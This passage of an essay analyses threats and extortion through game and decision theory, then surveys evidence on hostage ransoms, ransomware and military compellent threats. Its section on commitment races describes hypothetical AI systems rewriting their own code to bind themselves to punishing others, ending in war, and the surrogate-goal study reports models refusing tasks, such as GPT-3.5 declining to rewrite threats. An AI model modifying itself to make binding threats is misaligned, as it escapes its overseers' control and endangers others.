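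Another commenter argued that game theory cannot supply the missing idea of fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing some apples, and Bob says he deserves more because each apple is worth 2 to him and only 1 to her. Doubling all of Bob's numbers would not change anything he does, so his behaviour could not show that he is right. They would have to argue about who is hungrier or who weighs more, which the game's payoffs don't include.

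Another suggestion was to compare what people do with some default action. If the default is that the proposer and responder never deal with each other, her refusal leaves him with nothing, which is what he had before. He is also glad to be playing, because he can get $5 by making a fair offer. This is probably the best argument that she isn't threatening him. But it also applies to the quarrel about the dishes. By leaving, the man would only return his partner to being single, and she may be glad that they met. Anyone who uses this argument to defend the responder therefore has to say that the man is only bargaining hard too, or find some other difference between the two cases.

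One commenter thought that graded acceptance avoids the problem because it lacks the spite of refusing every low offer. The LessWrong post's author replied that refusing some of the time is still a threat. That seems right. Graded acceptance is less destructive, but each refusal still costs both sides money and makes sense only as a way to influence what proposers offer.

A responder may truly prefer getting nothing to accepting an insulting offer. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting* calls such a person a Kantian and contrasts her with a Hobbesian, who wants the same benefits without having that preference. Refusing an insulting offer is the Kantian's best reply, so when she tells the proposer she will refuse, she is only warning him. The Hobbesian can get a larger share in the same way only if there are enough real Kantians.

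Someone else in the LessWrong discussion accepted that the responder is making a threat and concluded that threats can be worth making and worth giving in to. If a responder demands $8 and the proposer always offers $5, both get nothing. With graded acceptance, he would offer her the $8 less than 62.5% of the time, so that she averages less than the $5 she could have had from a fair split. At 60%, she averages $4.80 and he averages $1.20. This approach doesn't need a definition of a threat, but it still depends on treating $5 as the fair split.

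### The Michigan voters

Alexander's essay *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* is about a political version of the same problem. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a group of Muslims in Michigan backed Donald Trump over Vice President Kamala Harris because they were angry that the Biden administration supported Israel. Alexander says they knew that Trump supported Israel even more. They feared that Democrats would ignore a group that always voted for them, and hoped that losing its votes would make the party work harder to win them back.

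Alexander's first idea was that each voter should roll a die, voting for Harris on a 1, 2, 3 or 4 and for Trump on a 5 or 6. The group would tell Harris that all its members would vote for her if she changed her policy. He then noticed a drawback, which is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the group has 90,000 voters:

| What the group does if Harris refuses | Votes for Harris | Votes for Trump | Harris's lead within the group | What she adds to her lead by agreeing |
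|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes for Trump | 0 | 90,000 | −90,000 | 180,000 |
| Members pair opposite votes | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Everyone stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Everyone rolls a die | 60,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Rolling the die puts a third as much pressure on Harris as threatening to vote for Trump outright. As Alexander says, the group might as well be a third of its size.

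Yudkowsky told him that voting for Trump "looks like a threat". These voters would have no reason to do it if Harris were not going to respond, because it would hurt them too. He suggested that they instead vote in pairs, with one person voting for Harris and another in the same region voting for Trump. The votes would cancel each other, but they would still show that the group was willing to turn out. In his view, only the unpaired votes for Trump look like a threat.

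One reader objected that votes add up, so voting for Trump does the same thing to Harris as staying at home, only more strongly. Yudkowsky agreed that the effects are similar, but used the artwork example to explain why he thinks the two choices are still different. Another reader objected that the answer depends on the baseline. If these voters preferred Harris to Trump, they would have voted for her without any campaign, giving her a lead of 90,000. Compared with that, everything in the table hurts both her and them, including the paired votes.

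This is a serious objection because Yudkowsky's definition seems to support it. He compares an act with what both sides would do if they were not coordinating and had never heard of each other. Voters who preferred Harris would then presumably vote for her. He could reply that people are free to withhold their votes, just as they are free to keep their money, so the right comparison is with staying at home. By that comparison, only voting for Trump as a group is a threat. The die roll is not a threat, even though it sends Trump 30,000 votes, because it still leaves Harris ahead.

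Another reader asked why the group was not punishing Trump, who was offering it even less. Activists who use this strategy say that the Democrats can be influenced and Trump can't. Choosing the target most likely to respond is what one would expect of a threatener. (According to yet another reader, some of these voters really did think Trump would be better. If so, they were not threatening anyone by voting for him.)

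Alexander expected the threat to backfire. He thought Harris would do nothing, or even move further away from what the group wanted, because rewarding the threat would invite every other group to copy it. The group would then have no voice in the party and would have made a Republican victory more likely. He considered whether she might give in too late for other groups to copy the threat, but thought this would make her look weak.

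The strategy also rewards the more hostile candidate. Trump would gain votes because he was so opposed to the group that it didn't try to bargain with him, while Harris would lose votes because she might have listened. If many groups behaved like this, candidates would do better by becoming completely hostile to them. Alexander concluded that the group should do something that leaves Harris better off than Trump, as the die roll does.

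Alexander suggested that the group organise without threatening anyone. Teachers' unions, for example, reliably vote for the Democrats, and the party still seems to work hard to please them. But he admitted that organised groups get concessions partly because everyone knows they could switch sides together, so organising may be a more polite version of the same threat. These are all predictions, and a single election could hardly test them.

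### What an unclear line costs

Yudkowsky told Alexander that the concept of a threat is "not theoretically solid". When readers of *Project Lawful* tried to define it exactly, they produced the longest Discord thread in the novel's history. Yudkowsky has also said that he and his colleagues have not published a paper on extortion partly because so many problems remain unsolved.

For a target facing a customs officer with a torch or the blackmailer with her program, this matters little, since every test gives the same result. The advice to refuse threats is much less useful when the tests disagree. Suppose a proposer thinks $4 is a fair offer and regards the responder's vow to refuse it as a threat, while she thinks he is trying to exploit her. He won't raise his offer because he doesn't want to reward a threat, and she won't accept it because she thinks it is unfair. Both get nothing, though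 each is following Yudkowsky's advice as they understand it.

People also have a stake in how others describe their actions. A customs officer would like traders to think of his demand as a tax. A seller who calls all haggling a threat can feel principled while losing sales that would have benefited her.

A target can sometimes avoid the problem by asking what would happen if it refused every proposal of a certain kind. Lenders would go on repossessing valuable houses even if borrowers ignored them, but Alice would stop threatening to press her button if nobody ever paid her. In the ultimatum game, though, the question has no single answer. If proposers all ignored vows to refuse $4, responders would have no reason to make them, but if responders all kept those vows, proposers would have no reason to offer $4.

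## When both sides can commit

If a target will refuse to pay no matter what, a threatener who checks its policy has no reason to threaten it. But a threatener can commit too. If Alice will press her button on anyone who refuses, whatever she learns about them beforehand, a target that checks her policy does best to pay. Each side gains by fixing its policy if the other will adapt, and skill at decision theory doesn't determine which of them adapts.

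### The symmetry objection

Suppose Alice and Bob can each either fix a policy without looking at the other's, or look first and then choose a best reply. With the usual numbers, the results are:

| | Bob refuses without looking | Bob looks and gives his best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens without looking | Alice loses $500, Bob loses $10,000 | Bob pays Alice $1,000 |
| Alice looks and gives her best reply | Nothing happens | No definite result |

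The last case has no definite result because neither Alice nor Bob has a policy for the other to look at. Bob loses nothing by refusing if Alice looks at his policy, and Alice gains $1,000 by threatening if Bob looks at hers. If each assumes that the other will look, Alice threatens, Bob refuses, and she presses the button.

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) discusses the popular advice to demand a fair share and meet unfair demands with graded acceptance. He argues that this settles the matter only if nearly all capable agents do the same, or if those who deal with such an agent choose a best reply to its policy. He sees no reason to be confident that they will choose a best reply. An agent that follows this advice doesn't choose a best reply to other agents' policies, because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the others may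 reason the same way.

Nearly all capable agents might choose to be fair if they reasoned alike, because each one's decision would then also settle what the others decided. DiGiovanni objects that two agents can both accept logical decision theory and still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or simplify their calculations in different ways. There may also be no single best method to converge on. An AI system will learn to demand more if its opponents have mostly given in than if they have mostly fought.

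The best choices for Alice and Bob therefore depend on what they believe about each other. Suppose that when both look, there is a 50% chance that Bob ends up paying. Alice then does better by threatening without looking if she thinks there is less than a 50% chance that Bob has fixed his policy. Bob does better by refusing without looking if he thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that Alice has fixed hers. If she puts the chance at 30% and he puts it at 3%, both reasonably commit without looking, and Bob loses everything. Both would have been better off if she had never threatened him, but DiGiovanni points out that a choice can turn out badly for everyone and still have been the best one given what each side knew.

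The same arguments apply to both sides, but one side usually has more to lose. A clash is twenty times as bad for Bob as for Alice, so he needs to be much surer of her than she needs to be of him. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks that people who are certain of it are relying on bad arguments.

### Commitment races

Two sides are in a commitment race when each gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts as both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. They also give in to credible threats, however those threats came about, unless they have enough reputation at stake. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely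 control what the others do.

One side commits "first" only if the other learns of that commitment before making its own. A commitment that Alice made last year can't influence Bob until he hears of it, so if he commits before then, she was not first in this sense.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think about game theory and then change their own code so that they will heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the systems are dividing ten units of energy and the first has no use for more than five. The Nash solution gives each system five. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first 3⅓ and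 the second 6⅔, two thirds of the most each could use. The first therefore demands five units and the second demands 6⅔, which add up to more than the ten available, and the systems end up at war although neither meant to take more than its fair share.

Kokotajlo argues that thinking for longer before committing is risky even for an intelligent agent that sees this problem coming, because it may learn about other agents' commitments and then want to give in to them. All the agents would benefit if everyone took their time, but each one benefits from committing early, when it knows less. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she had no way to bind herself to the threat. AI systems might find it easier to commit, since they could alter their code, though Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

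Updateless agents avoid part of this problem because they don't need to rush into commitments. They can always do what a wiser version of their past self would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent clashes in which one side had failed to think of a compromise. But an updateless agent also avoids letting its demands depend on information that would weaken its bargaining position, including what the other side demands. Two updateless agents are therefore like two drivers playing Chicken who can't see each other. Suppose again that each driver loses 100 in a crash, and that a driver who swerves alone loses 1 while the other gains 5. Suppose also that neither gains or loses if both swerve. A driver should then go straight if he is more than about 95% sure that the other will swerve, so two drivers who are each 96% sure will both go straight and crash.

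Unlike these drivers, an updateless agent can look at what the other side has done, but it has to decide how much to let that affect its actions. The more it does, the more easily it can avoid a clash, but the more easily others can exploit it. The right balance depends on what the agent initially expected of others, so agents with different expectations may choose policies that clash. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help, just as a Go program that improves will beat more people but won't beat an equally improved copy of itself any more often.

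### The rock with $9 painted on it

Christopher King's post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a much simpler opponent. In his version of the ultimatum game, two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, both players get what they named. Otherwise they get nothing. One of the players is a rock with "$9" painted on it. An agent that gives its best reply to the rock names $1, because any higher number would get it nothing, and the rock gets $9.

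An LDT agent can't do that well against a copy of itself. The two copies reason alike, so they get the same amount on average, and with at most $10 to share, neither can average more than $5. If LDT agents give their best reply to rocks, then a rock does better against an LDT agent than another LDT agent would.

This seems to contradict Yudkowsky's claim that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, since it could just behave like one. According to King, the LDT opponent can tell a rock from a player imitating one. If a player names $9 because it expects the opponent to give in, the opponent refuses, so as not to reward players for turning themselves into rocks. The opponent accepts the $9 demand only from a rock whose number was never chosen for a reason.

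King extends this to every possible agent, arguing that there is always some game in which something else would do better in the agent's place. If an agent always names $1 against the $9 rock, the rock gets $9 against that agent, while the agent averages at most $5 against its copy. If the agent sometimes names more than $1 against the $9 rock, it averages less than $1 in that game, and a rock with "$1" painted on it would do better.

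The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that being a $9 rock is a good strategy in general, since two $9 rocks that play each other get nothing. One commenter objected that the game is unfair, in the sense that defenders of FDT use, because the result depends on how a player arrived at its number as well as on the number. King replied that, in that case, LDT agents shouldn't count as fair either, and that anyone who follows a theory should expect to meet other people who follow it. This seems to be a good reply, because a theory of bargaining should cover bargaining between two people who both know the theory.

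An LDT agent can also play the same role as the rock. In the ordinary ultimatum game with whole-dollar offers, Yudkowsky thinks that an updateless responder facing a CDT proposer will reject any offer below $9, and that the proposer will foresee this and offer $9. But he says the case of two LDT agents seems less straightforward.

People who think LDT agents should refuse threats have two answers to the rock. One is graded acceptance. If the agent names $1 slightly less than five times in nine, the $9 rock averages just under $5, so nobody gains by sending one. The agent then averages about 55 cents instead of the $1 it could have had, a loss that follows from King's argument. That loss may be worth accepting to deter people who would otherwise send rocks, but it gains the agent nothing if nobody sent the rock.

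The other answer is to give in to natural rocks but never to rocks that somebody made in order to get people to give in. One objector applied this to a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards him. Presumably he should swerve, and he should also swerve for a charging animal too stupid to have thought about how he would react. But then anyone who wants to exploit him should try to look like a boulder, or avoid thinking about his reactions at all. Defenders of refusal answered that swerving for natural boulders doesn't bring more of them down the hill, whereas someone who makes himself like a boulder because he expects some drivers to swerve is making a threat, even if he never thought about this driver in particular.

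The driver can follow this principle only if he can tell man-made boulders from natural ones. Suppose he can't, and he loses 1 by swerving and 100 by being hit. If he always swerves, he loses 1 for every boulder of either kind. If he never swerves, people stop making boulders, but he loses 100 for each natural one. Never swerving is therefore better only if people would otherwise make more than 99 boulders for every natural one. A few well-disguised threateners can thus exploit him, and he has no good way to stop them.

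The disguise becomes less useful as more people adopt it. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), pointed out that if most rocks in the ultimatum game came from unfair bargainers, players would learn to suspect and refuse every rock. This would limit how common such disguises could become but wouldn't eliminate them.

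### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what happens when each side's commitment can depend on the other's. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the players submit programs that can read each other, as in Yudkowsky's Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

One such program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1. The two programs cooperate only if they match exactly, so later versions look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. None of this requires LDT. DiGiovanni points out that a CDT agent can submit the same program, because the programs affect each other causally,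 by reading each other's code.

Programs like this help when both sides want the same outcome and only need to be sure of each other, but they help much less when the sides want different outcomes. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues, proves that in a two-player game, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium with the right pair of conditional commitments. The players must be able to reach the outcome together, if necessary by tossing a shared coin, and each must get at least the amount that the other can't stop him from getting.

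Many of these equilibria are unfair. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, suppose Alice and Bob submit these programs:

- Alice's program defects 60% of the time and cooperates 40% of the time if Bob has submitted the program below, and otherwise always defects.
- Bob's program cooperates if Alice has submitted the program above, and otherwise defects.

Alice then averages 4.2 and Bob averages 1.2. If Bob switched to any other program, her program would always defect and he would get at most 1. If Alice switched, his program would defect and she would get at most 1 too, so neither has a reason to change. Alice could raise her average to 4.33, at which point Bob would do just as well by defecting. Press and Dyson's extortioner has the same upper limit.

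With the button, the result can be even more one-sided. Suppose Alice submits a program that presses the button unless Bob's program pays her $9,000, and Bob submits one that pays her $9,000 as long as she doesn't change hers. Bob is left with $1,000, but any other program would leave him with nothing. In another equilibrium, Bob's program never pays and Alice's never presses the button. The theorem shows that successful extortion and successful refusal can both be stable, but it gives no reason to expect one over the other.

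### Suggested ways out

Targets might break the symmetry by working together. Alice needs more than a third of her targets to pay, so if 70 out of 100 agree never to pay, she loses money by threatening all of them. The 70 could also agree to compensate anyone she punishes. If she ruined one of them as a warning, the others would need to contribute only about $145 each, much less than the $1,000 she is demanding. But this insurance is useless if she has already committed to punishing everyone who refuses, because all 70 would be ruined at once.

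Threateners could also work together, sharing the $500 cost of each punishment until the targets learned to pay. Cooperation therefore favours targets only if they are better at it than threateners. They may well be worse, because a member of their group who is threatened can save $9,000 by quietly paying.

Another proposal is to make every commitment binding only after a delay. Suppose two drivers announce within a second of each other that they will drive straight, and neither announcement is binding for a minute. Before the minute is up, each driver sends in a sealed final decision, and only the one who announced second can make his decision depend on hers. He writes that he will withdraw his commitment unless she withdraws hers, so she drives straight and he swerves. The delay also gives them time to think of something better. He might offer to stop, publicly admit that she is braver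 and pay her a small sum, if she stops too.

The system seems sensible for agents who are willing to use it. Both drivers know that only the second has a safe option, so it is fairly obvious who should yield. But he can still ignore it and go straight, hoping she will lose her nerve. The system also has to be the only way to commit credibly, since a driver who could bind himself immediately in another way would have won the race before the minute began.

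*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, and a superintelligent AI could refuse to look until it had thought things through. Each side would then claim roughly half, with limited penalties if the claims overlapped. In the post's example, each side claims 51% of a pie. Each lets the other keep 49%, minus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each penalty increases the other until both sides are left with 47%.

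An overlap of two points therefore reduces their combined share by six points, which is tolerable, but the losses grow quickly. If both sides claimed 60% under the same rule, each would end up with 20%, and if both claimed two thirds, nothing would be left. So the rule helps only when the two sides already more or less agree.

The post's author soon became less confident, and on 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side in enough detail to be influenced by it. Three days later the author described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, to give in to anyone who fixed an ultimatum before knowing about the exception. This would avoid a disastrous clash with them, and it couldn't encourage anyone to fix an ultimatum, because it only covers those who did so without knowing about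 it. But if every careful agent adds this exception, the careless ones who fix an ultimatum early will win, and there may be a commitment race after all.

Making clashes less destructive can cause problems too. Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal lets two sides with different ideas of fairness accept worse terms instead of fighting. DiGiovanni imagines a hostile AI that expects its opponent to back down without such an arrangement. The opponent might demand more if it knew that a destructive fight was ruled out, so the hostile AI refuses to take part. The opponent could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the arrangement, which is hard to do.

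### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal, an idea Baumann proposed in 2017, is meant to make failed threats harmless to the target without changing who gives in. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent handle his dealings with Alice, and he makes it care as much about stopping her from burning $500 of her own money as about stopping her from pressing the button. She can now demand $1,000 by threatening to burn $500. The agent is as likely to pay as it was before, and she loses as much as before if it refuses. But if it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

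Unlike a policy of refusing, this doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't need to estimate how likely she is to threaten him. However, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in when she threatens to press the button, but that could hurt him if she failed to notice the surrogate goal. She also has to believe that the agent really cares about the money she burns.

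In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other language models a surrogate goal of this kind. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them. In one, a dishonest company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted each model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

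In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 to bake pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions to make the responses more varied and to stop the models from giving in to pointless threats.

They then compared a simple prompt, fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired responses) and a three-step method. In the three-step method, the model first checks whether it has received a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the threat as the ordinary one and then responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the last one doesn't reveal that the original threat was harmless. If it did, the model might be less likely to give in. A variant used a model with extra training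 in the rewriting step.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in other decisions about burning money |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Slightly over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
| Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 only) | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat. An agent that took its surrogate goal too literally might, for example, waste Bob's money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but GPT-4 showed no such drop. The other methods had little or no effect on these tests.

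Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it did almost as well as fine-tuning on surrogate threats and had fewer side effects. But the method requires the model to rewrite threats, and GPT-3.5 refused so often that the method produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

The experiment shows that even models from 2023 and 2024 could treat a harmless threat much like a harmful one, at least when they had only two possible responses. Real targets have more choices. The restaurant owner could answer rumours with an advertising campaign, but it is hard to say what the equivalent response to someone burning money would be. The experiment also had no real threateners, so it could not test whether they would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

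## Refusal policies in kidnapping, ransomware and disputes between states

Since 1973 the United States government has said it will not make concessions to terrorists who take Americans hostage. Britain has a similar policy, while several other European governments reportedly pay ransoms. If a reputation for refusing protects a target, kidnappers should prefer French or German hostages to American or British ones. David Cohen, a senior American official, claimed in 2012 that kidnappers did have this preference, almost certainly because they knew which governments would not pay.

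### Do concessions bring more kidnappings?

Brandt, George and Sandler tested this claim in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They sorted kidnappings by the victims' countries into three groups: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten "concessionaires" whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. They fitted a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats the number of kidnappings in each period as varying randomly around an underlying rate. The model estimates from the data when that rate shifted and how it changed after kidnappers won concessions.

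Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by kidnappers encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimates were 26% to 57%. Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, had already found that past concessions did more to generate later kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did.

The best-known sceptic is Brian Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking at RAND in 1972 and later helped families and companies negotiate with kidnappers. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reports how often kidnappers won concessions in the cases that Brandt and colleagues studied:

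| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| The ten concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions slightly more often when they held Americans than when they held citizens of the countries that supposedly paid. Jenkins suggests that this reflects concessions by other governments and the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, which were meant to free hostages in Lebanon. Even after 2001, the rate of concessions for citizens of the countries that supposedly paid was only a little over twice the rate for Americans.

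Neither rate looks low enough to make kidnapping unprofitable. If kidnappers lose nothing when a demand fails, the payoff condition is met when the chance of payment exceeds the cost of the kidnapping divided by the ransom. At 10.7%, the ransom has to be more than about nine times the cost, and at 23.8%, more than about four times. According to Jenkins, Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas needed roughly 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentine guerrillas could raise more than that from one kidnapping. Such a group would profit at either rate, though it would still prefer a hostage from a paying country.

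Brandt and colleagues conclude that the United States and Britain avoided an 87% increase in the median rate of kidnappings by holding to their policy of refusing concessions after 2001. This estimate of kidnappings that didn't happen depends on the model being right about the effect of concessions. A ransom gives kidnappers money as well as a reason to expect more ransoms, so kidnappings could rise after a payment even if kidnappers ignored who refuses. A group's growing strength may also lead it both to win more concessions and to take more hostages. Eight of the ten concessionaires belong to the European Union, so similar results for concessionaires and for EU members hardly count as separate confirmations.

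Jenkins adds that al-Qaeda took many of its hostages in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans. He also doubts that kidnappers always know a victim's nationality beforehand.

### Why kidnappers might ignore a refusal policy

Kidnappers, including terrorists, took 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans, according to the database Jenkins used. They never took more than 19 Americans in a year, and Jenkins found no clear effect of the policy announced in 1973.

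New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and likewise finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The hostages included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. Per head of population, Italians were over three times as likely as Americans to be taken, which is what one would expect if refusing to pay deterred kidnappers. But Britain and France have similar populations and opposite reputations for paying, and their totals are almost the same. The right comparison would be relative to the number of each country's citizens in places like Iraq and the Sahara, which neither source provides.

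Jenkins gives several reasons why a refusal policy might not deter anyone. Some kidnappers have never heard of it. Others don't believe it, with some reason. The American government has never stopped families and companies from paying ransoms, and it has let other governments make concessions to free Americans. During the secret arms sales to Iran, the groups in Lebanon released some hostages and seized others, so they always had more to trade.

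Many kidnappers have no reason to care about the policy. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and Jenkins thinks most of them were criminals, who would take a family's money as readily as a government's. Terrorists may also want publicity, a shield against bombing or an excuse to kill the hostage. A group that gains more than it loses by killing a hostage is giving a warning rather than making a threat, and refusing to pay won't deter it.

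Refusal can also divert kidnappers to other targets. In the early 1970s, the Argentine government took a hard line, so guerrillas turned to companies, whose ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The policy may have protected government officials, but it did not stop the kidnappings.

Argentina's neighbours offer a rough comparison. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused to release prisoners, but the Tupamaros kept kidnapping people, partly for publicity. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the destruction of the groups, often by brutal means. He thinks there is stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it, though he admits he is "on soft ground".

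(Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, because religious fundamentalists dominated the period. This doesn't directly contradict Jenkins, since a group can suffer casualties without being destroyed.)

Refusal should work better against people who seize an embassy than against kidnappers in hiding. Hostage-takers surrounded by police can't kill a hostage and disappear, so they have more to lose by carrying out their threat. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* notes that embassy takeovers declined as governments became more resistant to demands. But governments were also fortifying their embassies at the time, which made takeovers harder to carry out.

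### What happened to the hostages

The harm from refusing is easier to see than the benefits. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, Islamic State released 14 of 16 continental Europeans. It murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity.

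Ransom policy probably explains part of this difference, but jihadist groups also had other reasons to kill Americans. France is a partial test of this, because it was also a prominent enemy of these groups but got many of its hostages back. After a failed rescue in 2010, the French government decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that raid. Some of those hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for them, so the deaths don't isolate the effect of withholding ransoms.

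A rough calculation suggests that refusing to pay would have to prevent a large share of kidnappings to reduce the number of hostages executed. Jenkins cites a study from West Point, the American military academy, which found that jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. Suppose that paying would lower the American figure to 12% but increase kidnappings by 87%, the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues. For every 100 Americans kidnapped under a policy of refusal, 187 would be kidnapped under a policy of paying. About 22 of the 187 would be executed, compared with 47 of the 100.

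On these figures, refusing to pay leads to more hostage deaths than it prevents, even if it deters many kidnappings. That would change if jihadist groups went on executing more than 25% of their American hostages after the United States began to pay, which is quite possible given their hostility. The calculation also leaves out the suffering of the 87 extra captives and anyone the kidnappers killed with the ransom money. A government might therefore have good reasons to refuse even if refusing deterred nobody, and Jenkins makes the same point about cutting off funds to terrorists.

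### Ransomware

Besides locking files, ransomware gangs often steal copies to publish if the victim doesn't pay. Ransomware attacks are far more common than political kidnappings, but most figures on payment come from private firms. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, reported that about 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and about 25% at the end of 2024. Its clients are not a random sample of victims. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total ransomware payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to a little over $800 million in 2024.

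Attacks don't seem to have fallen to match. The gangs' websites named more victims in 2024 than in any earlier year, but that is a poor measure of attacks. Gangs mostly name victims who haven't paid, so the lists can grow just because more victims refuse.

The payoff condition helps explain why ransomware attacks continue. Leaving files locked costs a gang almost nothing, so ransoms only have to cover the cost of breaking in. If an attack costs $20,000 and the ransom is $400,000, attacking is profitable as long as more than 5% of victims pay. If the payment rate fell from 85% to 25%, the gang's expected profit per attack would fall from $320,000 to $80,000, but it would still have reason to attack.

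It isn't clear how many of those who refuse do so as a matter of policy. A company with good backups has less to lose by refusing, so one that decides case by case may turn down a ransom it would once have paid.

Some governments have tried to make refusal binding by law. North Carolina and Florida forbid state agencies and local governments to pay ransomware demands, and in July 2025 the British government said it intended to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Such a ban is a commitment device for the target. But a gang that breaks into whatever systems it finds may not know that its victim is covered, or may not believe that the victim will obey. Italy and Colombia both outlawed kidnapping ransoms for a while, with little apparent effect according to Jenkins, who also warns that such laws can drive negotiations underground.

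### Threats between states

States rarely hide the outcome of a threat as thoroughly as companies hide ransom payments. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another materially change the existing situation, and threatened military force if it didn't. It excludes deterrent threats, such as a warning not to invade. The targets complied fully in 87 cases, or 41.4%.

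| Type of threat | Number of cases | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spends more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger does not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other cases | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilises troops or makes another show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

If targets comply at the overall rate of 41.4%, and ignoring the effort of preparing the threat, a threat is worth making when the challenger would lose less from a refusal than about 71% of what it would gain from compliance. For challengers that outspent their targets, the limit is 57%. A strong state may easily stay within these limits, because it can sometimes take what it wants by force. Sechser counts the American threat to Iraq in 1990 as a failure because Saddam Hussein rejected it, even though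 the United States and its allies then drove his army out of Kuwait. Some challengers may hope for a refusal, since it would give them a pretext for war.

Surprisingly, weaker states' threats succeed more often. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, explains this through the target's reputation. A state that gives in may invite more demands, so it can lose much more than the thing demanded. A challenger that understood this could win compliance by asking for less or offering something in return. But Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the target's loss, so they don't offer enough.

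His main example is the Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. UVA Batten's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* compares this with Russia's failed threats against Ukraine before the invasion of 2022. In both cases the weaker side fought much better than the invader had expected. In Ellsberg's terms, the target's critical risk was higher than the challenger realised. But refusing did not keep the threatener away in either case, and the targets suffered terribly.

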